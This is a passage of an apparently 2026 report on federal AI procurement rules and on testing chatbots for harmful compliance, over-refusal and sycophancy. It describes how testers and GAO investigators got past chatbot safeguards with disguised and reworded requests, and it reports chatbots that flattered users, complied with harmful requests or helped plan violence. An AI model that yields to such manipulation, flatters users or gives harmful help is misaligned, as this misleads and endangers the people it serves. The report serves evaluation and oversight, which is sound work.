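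National security systems are exempt from the memo, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. The memo therefore does not cover the Pentagon's use of Grok on classified systems. Models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences are also exempt, but agencies should still check them before use. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and its expiry would not cancel the executive order.

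### GSA's contract clause

Unlike an OMB memo, which binds agencies, a contract clause binds the company that signs the contract. GSA's first draft of such a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is dated 6 March. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that GSA gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to all its schedule contracts through one mass modification. After an outcry, GSA extended the deadline, published a new draft in June and took comments again.

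GSA issued the final text in late September as a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue from which agencies buy Grok.

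The clause changed a great deal before it was final. The table is based on the March draft, the comparison in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and the account of the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
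|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any AI that a contractor provides or uses in the work | Wherever a language model processes government data | Only where the government is buying the AI |
| Duty on the contractor | "Commercial efforts" to meet both principles | "Ensure" that the model meets both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the problem is fixed | Until the problem is fixed | At any time |
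| Contractor's bill if GSA ends the contract for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | The same, up to a cap set in advance | No more than 25 per cent of the affected order |

The contractor's duty matters most for a model's behaviour. Language models often make factual mistakes, so a company that promised to "ensure" truthful answers would breach its contract almost immediately. Under a "reasonable efforts" standard, a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. The government would have to show that the company had not tried hard enough in designing, training and configuring the model. This standard is fairer, but a breach is much harder to prove.

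GSA also removed the ban on building partisan judgements into a model. The clause no longer lists the two Unbiased AI Principles, but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to them on request. OMB still requires contract terms on both principles, and it is unclear whether the remaining GSA language meets that requirement. A cautious agency might add its own neutrality term.

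A passage in the March draft, later deleted, gave the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA published the draft a week after the Journal reported that GSA's own reviewers had found Grok too ready to comply with unsafe requests. Anthropic had refused a similar demand from the Pentagon.

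There is a case for it, because an analyst who studies terrorist propaganda or malicious code has good reason to ask for material that a vendor's policy forbids, and a government may not want a company to decide which lawful work it can do. But many of a model's protections come from the vendor's policies. An agency that waives those protections by contract has to replace them with its own, and few agencies are ready to. Pullin and colleagues note that both provisions were gone by June, when GSA limited the licence to the purposes in the contract and to commercially available features.

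### The right to test and the duty to report changes

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. GSA can therefore test for harmful compliance, which falls under "safety", and for sycophancy, which the open-ended list allows. M-26-04 leaves out both problems, and the quoted text does not require GSA to test for either.

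In the March draft, GSA planned to use its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and keep them secret. A vendor cannot train a model to pass questions it has never seen, but secrecy also leaves a company that fails with no way to show that the test was bad. The June draft required GSA to reveal its benchmarks only when it used a finding of bias to justify action against a contractor.

The March wording also limited the tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Testing that system makes sense if the aim is to learn what employees will see. But Whitman's staff ran models with no system prompt and with a hostile one, and GSA's finding about Grok concerned unguarded configurations. A contractor could have argued that the draft did not cover such runs, at least for a finished chatbot. The sentence Will quotes from the final clause refers simply to assessments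 "of the LLM", which seems to allow more kinds of tests.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven calendar days if a material change materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers worse or less truthful. For an agency that tested Grok in June 2025, such a notice would have been the only formal warning that its results no longer applied, although anyone on X could have seen the change in July before the notice was due. The contractor also decides whether a change is material, and a week is a long delay when a chatbot has a million users.

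The March draft dealt better with replacement models because it gave agencies a better chance to test a new model before the switch, instead of reading a notice about it a week later. Contractors were to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time an agency could put the same questions to both and compare the answers.

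According to Wiley's alert, a contractor must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability when compliance depends on how the customer configures and deploys the model. If Grok needs a protective system prompt, its seller arguably now has to tell agencies so and help them write one. GSA's announcement of the 2025 deal did not mention this. GSA also gave the clause priority over a vendor's conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its click-through agreement to undo what it agreed to in the contract.

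### Objections from contractors and critics

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the most common complaint was that the June draft placed duties on the wrong company. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a model it had not built, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia, by contrast, feared that duties would fall on publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even though these publishers may never see government data.

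The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a large share of sales under GSA contracts, wrote *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). According to Will, the coalition argued that contractors acting as intermediaries cannot "guarantee model neutrality" or stop a commercial provider from having people review content. The argument is strong because a reseller of Grok, for example, cannot retrain it and may have no right to see its system prompt.

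GSA accepted much of it. Subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. The company that signs the contract must use "best efforts" to vet them, and it is still responsible for carrying out the clause. Keeping it responsible seems right, because an agency needs one party to hold accountable, and a reseller that cannot get answers from a developer can choose not to sell that developer's model.

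Contractors were less successful on timing. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had asked for a phased introduction and warned about the compliance burden, but GSA made the final clause effective about three weeks after issuing it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" but said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

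Other critics were more concerned about how the government might use the neutrality requirement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, and noted that the executive order limits what GSA can change while it remains in force.

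Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the government to test models for bias. But she objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said could mean different things to different people. An official might use it to reject a vendor for content the administration dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, sees a similar risk in "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", which a determined official could also interpret broadly. But he thinks the shorter final version leaves less opportunity for political misuse.

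GSA's reply, through a spokesperson, was that it had been "highly collaborative" and had clarified definitions and obligations. That is true of the drafting history, but "unsolicited ideological content" is still in the clause, and the published accounts give no definition of it. The risk that McSherry describes is greater because the government can now suspend a model at any time, without waiting for a performance problem. GSA could reduce it by publishing the standard it applies, even if it kept the individual questions secret. (How anyone measures political neutrality in a model is a subject of its own, and comes later.)

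The wider weakness of the rules is that they rely on vendors to assess themselves. The developer supplies both the card that M-26-04 requires and the bias evaluations that an agency may request. M-25-21 also lets an agency send its test material to the vendor and accept the results. A company that wants a sale has a strong incentive to report the benchmark and configuration on which its model scored best.

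Agencies have good reasons to start with the vendor's evidence. Defenders of this arrangement can say that developers know their models best and have far more testers than any agency. It would also be wasteful for every agency to repeat the same general tests. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, presumably in part because vendors would refuse to sell. But someone without a stake in the sale still has to check the vendor's evidence. GSA's own reviewers did so for Grok and found a problem that the price list does not mention.

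In M-25-21, OMB already tells agencies to reuse one another's resources, including "assessments of AI performance", which gives them a reason to share such findings. GSA's report on Grok would be especially useful to share because GSA sells Grok to every agency.

### Who tests what

GSA staff do the testing that comes closest to a suitability assessment when they check models for USAi. Under the new clause, GSA no longer has to rely on vendors' goodwill for access to a product under contract. But the clause does not make the testers independent of the people who negotiate the deals, or require GSA to finish testing before it puts a model on sale.

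An agency that uses a model for high-impact purposes has to test it. The agency is also the only body well placed to test the model on its own work, such as its regulations, forms and correspondence. For example, a benefits office can take a hundred old cases with known outcomes, ask the model about each one and count the errors. It can then run the cases again with a hint at the wrong answer in each prompt and count how many of the model's answers change. Neither test requires access to the model's code.

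NIST's model-testing office, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), mostly looks for national-security dangers and has also evaluated Chinese models. Since March 2026 it has had an agreement with GSA, which could bring its expertise into ordinary purchasing. The office is too small to check every update to every chatbot on GSA's price list, so its most valuable contribution might be to design tests that GSA and other agencies can run themselves.

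The National Security Agency's known review of Grok was classified, so a civilian agency deciding whether to give its staff a chatbot probably can't read it. The NSA's concerns may also have little to do with office work. A model that leaks sensitive information under attack endangers an intelligence agency, however well it writes memos. But even a perfectly secure model may flatter a contracting officer into a bad award.

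The same distinction applies to the voluntary framework for testing frontier (the most capable) models that the White House settled in August 2026. Officials said that month that the government would review only closed models for possible security risks, not open ones, though this could change as the technology advances, according to New York Times reporting cited by Will. Such a review could establish that a new model gives little help to someone planning a cyberattack. An agency would be mistaken to treat that finding as approval for general federal use, because the reviewers would not have checked whether the model gives sound advice or admits when it is unsure.

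The focus on closed models also leaves a gap for agencies that buy open-weight ones. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July arguing that closed models are "not inherently safe", since they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. That is a fair reason to review closed models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections or run it without any. An agency that gets one through a contractor therefore needs to know what the contractor changed. M-26-04 lets the agency ask for this information, but only as one of the optional disclosures.

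All these testers belong to the executive branch, which is also the customer and promotes the deals through GSA. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and it tested Grok and three other chatbots covertly, so vendors had no chance to prepare.

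## How do testers find out whether a model will carry out harmful requests?

Testers give a model one list of requests it should refuse and another of harmless requests that sound similar, then count the wrong responses to each. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a less structured method in its covert test. Its investigators kept rewording their requests until they got what they wanted. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same product.

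### From a list of requests to a score

Suppose GSA wants to test Heron, the imaginary chatbot. Its testers start by writing requests that no federal employee should get help with, such as one for an email that pretends to be from the payroll office to collect colleagues' passwords. Some requests are direct. Others, called jailbreaks, include a false story about who is asking and why, or text meant to override the model's rules.

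A model's score can depend largely on the test's mix of blunt and disguised requests. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, gave Grok 4 three sets of 100 prompts around the time of its launch in July 2025, and people graded the answers. Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 11 of the straightforward harmful requests, 15 of the overtly malicious ones and 90 of the jailbreaks. A seller or a rival could therefore truthfully report a failure rate of 11 per cent or 90 per cent, depending on which set they cited.

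Next, GSA's testers write the harmless requests. A security officer preparing a training session may ask for the warning signs of a fake payroll email, and a system administrator may ask how to kill a frozen process. A model that has learned to react to alarming words will refuse both requests.

The testers then fix the configuration: the exact version of the model, its system prompt, any filters and any tools it can use. They make each request several times because a language model picks its words partly by chance and may refuse nine times, then comply on the tenth. Finally, a grader reads every answer and marks whether the model refused, helped or did something in between, such as giving a general explanation without the dangerous details. The grader can be a person, but testers often use another language model because a large test produces thousands of answers.

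### Why a test needs two error rates

If testers make F attempts with forbidden requests and the model carries out C of them, its harmful-compliance rate is C/F. If they make H attempts with harmless requests and the model refuses R of them, its over-refusal rate is R/H.

Either rate is easy to bring to zero on its own. A program can avoid complying with any harmful request by replying "I can't help with that" to everything, or avoid over-refusing by answering everything. Suppose GSA tests two versions of Heron with 200 requests of each kind.

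| | Forbidden requests carried out | Harmful-compliance rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Heron | 2 of 200 | 1% | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Relaxed Heron | 8 of 200 | 4% | 6 of 200 | 3% |

The strict version's harmful-compliance rate is a quarter of the relaxed version's, but it also refuses far more legitimate requests, and most of the alarming-sounding questions that federal staff ask are legitimate. Suppose staff ask 10,000 such questions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Over ten days, strict Heron would help with one malicious request and refuse about 45,000 legitimate ones, while relaxed Heron would help with four malicious requests and refuse about 3,000 legitimate ones. Staff who keep getting refusals may take their work to an untested chatbot, so the strict version might not be safer in practice.

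The choice between them also depends on the harm. An agency might tolerate three more misleading emails every ten days, but not three more sets of working instructions for a chemical weapon. Testers should therefore report both rates separately for each kind of harm. In Scale AI's chemistry test, refusals did not become more common as the risk rose, which suggests that a single overall rate could hide the most serious failures.

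### Grok 4 with and without a system prompt

In July 2025 the security company SplxAI attacked Grok 4 in three configurations, using more than 1,000 scenarios. The first had no system prompt, and the second had a basic one, like one an ordinary software company might write. The third had a prompt produced by SplxAI's own "hardening" tool, which rewrites prompts to address weaknesses exposed by earlier attacks. The table combines SplxAI's figures with those in CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake*, which also cover GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time. Higher scores are better.

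| Model and configuration | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33% | 18% |
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.3% | 0.42% |
| Grok 4, basic prompt | 90.74% | 98.81% |
| Grok 4, hardened prompt | 93.6% | 100% |

SPLX (2025) explained that its security score covers jailbreaks and access to sensitive data, while its safety score covers harmful and illegal content, privacy violations and deception. The safety score comes closer to measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, Grok 4 failed to resist more than 99 per cent of them with no system prompt and about 1 per cent with a basic one. This is consistent with what GSA's reviewers later wrote about Grok in unguarded configurations.

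SplxAI sells a remedy for the problem it measured, which is a good reason to be careful with its figures. But in its results, the basic prompt accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the company's tool added only about three points on security and one on safety. The tool did more for "business alignment" (roughly, whether the model keeps to the job the business gave it), raising the score from 86.18 to 98.2 per cent. Even these gains may be overstated, because a prompt tuned on past attacks will tend to do well against similar ones. SplxAI's scores don't include an over-refusal rate, so an agency can't tell how much legitimate work the hardened version would refuse.

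Dorian Granoša, who led SplxAI's research, wrote that a single sentence from a user could get Grok to do something forbidden "with no resistance at all". That seems overstated for blunt requests, since Grok 4 safely handled 85 of Holistic AI's 100 overtly malicious prompts. SplxAI probably relied more on disguised requests, and the two companies may also have set up the model differently.

Poor behaviour without a system prompt was common in 2025, and Grok 4 was an extreme case. GPT-4o did better without a system prompt but still failed most of the tests. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published a month later, described GPT-5's default safety as "shockingly low" and reported that a basic prompt improved it greatly.

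Buyers had little other information about Grok 4, because xAI released it without the system card that developers usually publish. The company did not reply when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results. Such tests measure what a model is able to do, but an agency also needs to know whether the model will carry out harmful requests.

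### Can the buyer supply the protection?

SplxAI's results partly support Grok's defenders. An agency doesn't have to give employees a model without a system prompt, and a basic prompt takes little effort to write. An agency that writes its own can also tailor it to the work. For example, a fraud investigator needs to discuss scams in detail, and a model trained to refuse very strictly would get in the way. Granoša himself concluded that Grok could behave responsibly if it got "strict marching orders".

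Some teams will leave the basic prompt out. Suppose agencies build 100 systems on Grok 4, 95 with the basic prompt and five with none, and all face attacks like SplxAI's equally often. The 95 would fail about 1.2 per cent of the time and the other five about 99.6 per cent. The overall failure rate would be about 6 per cent, with the five unprotected systems causing four-fifths of the failures. Improving the prompts on the other 95 would hardly lower that rate. GSA would have to find the five unprotected systems, and it has no list of them.

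A system prompt is just text that the model reads along with the user's text, so a user can sometimes get the model to ignore it. About 9 percent of the security attacks still worked against the basic prompt. Agents also face hostile instructions hidden in the material they read.

For general federal use, the most informative score is the one for the weakest configuration that an agency can buy. GSA could reduce the risk by requiring the vendor to supply a protective prompt that is on by default. A hurried team would get the protection without doing anything, and a team with a good reason could still remove it.

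### GAO's covert test

GAO tested finished products, including any protections their makers had added. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the agency how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. The agency published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November.

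The investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a bomb scenario and two to an electrical grid scenario, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Further details come from *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentary on the test by the consultant Markus Brinsa. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four products. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the last answer. They planned to stop a test once a product gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

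Investigators got past the safeguards of all four products in less than 12 hours, using what GAO describes as common techniques. Along the way, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. All four products would have received a perfect score on a test that used only the prewritten prompts.

GAO also checked the quality of the information by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visiting some of the locations. Its investigators built nothing and could not verify every step. They counted information as viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, a lower standard than showing that an attack would succeed. Some of the material contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

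The companies replied to GAO. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. According to FedScoop, it also objected to the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, the new name of Grok's maker, said it worked to improve safety with each release. All four said their products had improved since the spring. They may well have, but measuring the improvement would take another covert test.

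The result is strong evidence that persistent people could get past the safeguards of all four products. It can't give a failure rate, and it can't support a ranking because GAO ran one test per product, used two scenarios and did not reveal which product had produced which plan. GAO also used consumer accounts, and the versions that agencies buy may have different protections.

It is harder to tell how much danger the chatbots added. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots put it together within hours, instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. Saving that much time could matter a great deal to someone planning an attack. To measure the saving, researchers would need to give the same task to two groups of real novices, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and compare their plans. All four of GAO's tests used a chatbot, and federal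 investigators played the novices.

Real cases don't settle the question either. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles using its model. The gunmen might have planned the attacks without AI, and the Yemen case doesn't show whether the model's refusals or the difficulty of the task stopped the users.

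### What counts as a failure

OpenAI got a very different number when it reviewed ChatGPT's part in the test. Brinsa reports that, in its letter to GAO, the company judged that three of 325 responses, or less than 1 per cent, fell short of its current policies, even though the investigators got what they were after in the test.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted single responses and GAO judged the whole attempt. If each response independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving away something dangerous, a tester who collected 325 responses would succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^325). A real tester may do better by learning from each refusal. Buyers therefore need to know both how often a model fails on a single request and how often it fails against someone who keeps trying for a fixed number of hours.

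Counting harmless prompts can also make the harmful-compliance rate for single responses look too low. FedScoop reported that Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said a company had sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts by outcome. About a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh did not name the company, though the total is close to OpenAI's. If the prompts that drew benign answers were themselves harmless, they should not count in the rate's denominator, since the model had nothing to refuse. Excluding them would change three failures in 325 (0.9 per cent) to three in about 217 (1.4 per cent).

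Graders also disagree about what counts as help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 by posing as users planning violence. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75 per cent of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In one case, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who had asked about school violence. A campus map is harmless in itself, so a grader would probably pass that answer unless they had read the earlier messages.

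That study held all ten products to the same standard, so the differences between them are more useful than the 75 per cent figure. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also actively discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses, compared with an average of 12 per cent for all ten. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5 per cent. But Claude was one of the four products that gave way to GAO's investigators a few months later, so a good score on set questions does not guarantee that a product will refuse a persistent user.

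Automatic graders make mistakes, which distort the scores of models that rarely comply the most. Suppose Heron carries out 10 of 1,000 forbidden requests, and the grading model catches 90 per cent of harmful answers but wrongly flags 3 per cent of safe ones. It flags nine of the ten harmful answers and about 30 of the 990 safe ones, so Heron's measured harmful-compliance rate is 3.9 per cent when its true rate is 1 per cent. A rival with a true rate of 2 per cent would score 4.7 per cent, so it would look only slightly worse than Heron despite being twice as likely to comply.

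Testers can correct for this if people grade a random sample of the same answers and work out how often the automatic grader is wrong. The corrected rate is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For Heron, that is (3.87 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 1 per cent. However, small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. An estimate of 2.5 per cent instead of 3 would give nearly 1.6 per cent.

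With a model this good, it is better for people to read all 39 or so flagged answers, which would take an afternoon at most, and to check a sample of the rest for harmful ones the grader missed. They should read whole conversations, since a user can collect a dangerous plan in pieces that each look innocent. Even a careful reader may not know whether technical instructions would work, so for the most dangerous subjects, testers need specialists to check the answers, as GAO's investigators did.

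## What is sycophancy, how is it measured, and what harm does it do?

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It takes at least four forms, and a test for one can miss the others.

### Four forms

Suppose a contracting officer is using Heron, the imaginary chatbot, for a purchase. Heron correctly tells her that a bid meets the delivery requirement. She says she doesn't think so, without giving a reason, and Heron gives in to the pressure, apologising and reversing its answer. Heron can also echo views she has already stated. If she mentions that she has always preferred fixed-price contracts and then asks which type suits the job, Heron recommends fixed-price. It gives the opposite advice to a colleague who states the opposite preference.

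The remaining forms of sycophancy can occur without any disagreement. She pastes in a muddled draft solicitation, and Heron overpraises it as clear and thorough. She then explains that she will split a large order into small ones to avoid holding a competition. Federal purchasing rules forbid this, but Heron endorses the plan as a practical way to save time.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for answers that protect a user's self-image too much. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told they did what was right for them.

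The forms of sycophancy don't reliably occur together. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on another sycophancy benchmark, reports correlations below 0.3 between the separate tests in a suite called Syco-bench. A buyer can therefore infer little about the other forms from a vendor's good score on one.

Endorsing the split order is bad advice, whereas writing the split orders for her would be harmful compliance. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that one fault can increase without the other: models trained to sound warm agreed with false beliefs more often but refused harmful requests about as often as before.

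A model is often right to change its answer in response to a user. If the officer points to an amendment that moved the delivery date, Heron should reconsider the bid. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for telling sycophancy from reasonable deference. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a challenge, the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift weakens the answer's grounding in fact and reasoning, for example by dropping a caveat or accepting a doubtful premise. The amendment case meets the first two conditions but not the third.

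An answer can be sycophantic by this definition without containing an error. If Heron tells the officer that her draft is ready when it should have told her to check two clauses first, it has flattered her even if the clauses turn out to be fine. People can apply the definition, but not very consistently. In a pilot, three people labelled 48 items. Their agreement score for the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue.

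### How training produces it

Researchers call training on people's preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) ÷ E[e^(βr)]

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, r is the answer's score from the scoring model built on those preferences, and β is how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. The covariance (Cov) and the average (E) are taken over the answers the model would have given before this training. Training gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers get more weight on average than correcting ones. If the training pushes only gently, agreement rises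 if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 20 per cent of the time, and the scoring model scores agreeing answers 1 and correcting answers 0. With β at 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers by e, about 2.7, and the rate of agreement rises to 40 per cent. With β at 2, it rises to 65 per cent. But if the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first, training with β at 1 would raise the rate to less than 3 per cent. Training of this kind amplifies an existing tendency, so it adds little agreement when the model is already confident of the correct fact.

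Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real scoring models give agreement a higher score than correction. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the winner was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Unlike the formula, this experiment did not assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

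However, preference training may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, testing the copy of each model that its developers had released after each stage of training. After the stage in which a model learns from worked examples, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

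The two findings are compatible. If scoring models score agreement higher than correction on a third of questions and lower on the rest, preference training could raise or lower an overall sycophancy score. The three models are also small, and a company that trains heavily on its users' ratings might see a larger effect. Still, a vendor that has cleaned up its preference data may not have fixed the problem, and a buyer could reasonably ask about the worked examples too.

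Ibrahim and colleagues showed in *Nature* that training on example replies alone can increase sycophancy. They took 1,617 real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed emotion.

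Three of the models were also retrained on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations. These versions mostly did as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' worse results. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. A buyer who looked only at those tests would have seen almost no change.

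An agency can cause a weaker version of this problem through its system prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in the system prompt, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it reached 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. An office that tells its chatbot to be friendly and supportive should therefore retest it.

### How testers measure it

In a pushback test, the tester asks a question and then objects to the answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used objections of increasing strength, from a bare "are you sure?" to a made-up citation. The made-up citations caused the most changes from right answers to wrong ones. Models that gave way usually kept doing so, with a persistence rate of 78.5 per cent.

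The wording of the objection can strongly affect the result. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval with small open models. Some objections named a particular answer, and others only told the model it was wrong. Naming an answer made models adopt the user's position 14 to nearly 50 percentage points more often. Moving the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question made one model give way 19 points more often and another about 8 points less often. If two vendors test pushback with different scripts, a buyer can't tell from their scores which model is better.

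To test for echoing with paired prompts, the tester asks the same question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion, and compares the answers. In a common variant, one of the three tests that Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran, the prompt begins with a short biography that reveals the user's views and then offers two positions to choose from. If the biographies are evenly split between the positions, a model that ignored them would match the user about half the time. The three finished models matched the user 92 to 94 per cent of the time.

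Many requests for advice have no correct answer, so some researchers compare models' answers with people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, and found that 11 leading models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more than the human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. This method is suitable for testing whether models endorse poor plans or bad conduct, but the results depend on whose advice sets the standard. Top-voted Reddit answers and newspaper advice columns reflect mainly American manners, and neither is an obvious authority on procurement.

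In a forced-choice test, the tester writes two replies to the same message, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and calculates which the model is more likely to produce. Longer replies tend to have lower total probability, so the tester compares the average log probability per token. The model doesn't write an answer, so no judge has to interpret one, and the test works even in languages the model writes badly. But it needs probabilities that vendors of closed commercial models do not fully disclose, and a preference between two scripted replies may not match what the model would write in a real conversation.

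### A model that never changes its mind

Suppose GSA asks Heron 200 questions with known answers and Heron gets 150 right. The testers then challenge every answer, including the correct ones. Heron abandons 30 of its 150 correct answers (20 per cent) and corrects 40 of its 50 errors (80 per cent). The table compares Heron with two much simpler programs that also start with 150 correct answers.

| | Correct answers abandoned | Errors corrected | Right at the end |
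|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 160 of 200 |
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 150 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 150 of 200 |
| Always adopts the user's answer | 150 of 150 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 200 |

The stubborn program gets a perfect score on the first rate, although no official could ever correct it, and the program that always gives in gets a perfect score on the second. Both rates are needed to show that Heron can tell a good objection from a bad one, at least some of the time. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) likewise found that a model's willingness to update does not mean that it updates selectively.

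Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that training a model to be less sycophantic can make it stubborn. They trained four small open models to keep their answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, one model gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often when given good evidence. Three of the four models showed this kind of trade-off on three of the four datasets. In the fourth model, the training did not reduce yielding. If a federal pass mark covered only how often a model gives up correct answers, vendors would have a reason to sell agencies stubborn models.

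Whether a model corrects an error also depends on how the correct challenge is presented. Ma and colleagues gave the models a reference note containing the evidence, because a test that only says "you're wrong" gives credit to a model that simply defers to the last speaker. When the same note began with "I think" and was presented as the user's own claim, the models corrected their errors 7 to 15 points less often. Testers should therefore report whether the challenge contained evidence and who seemed to supply it.

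The second rate is also harder to estimate. With 40 corrections out of 50, Heron's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. A better model makes fewer mistakes on the same 200 questions, so testers need harder questions to get enough mistakes to test.

### Results for recent models

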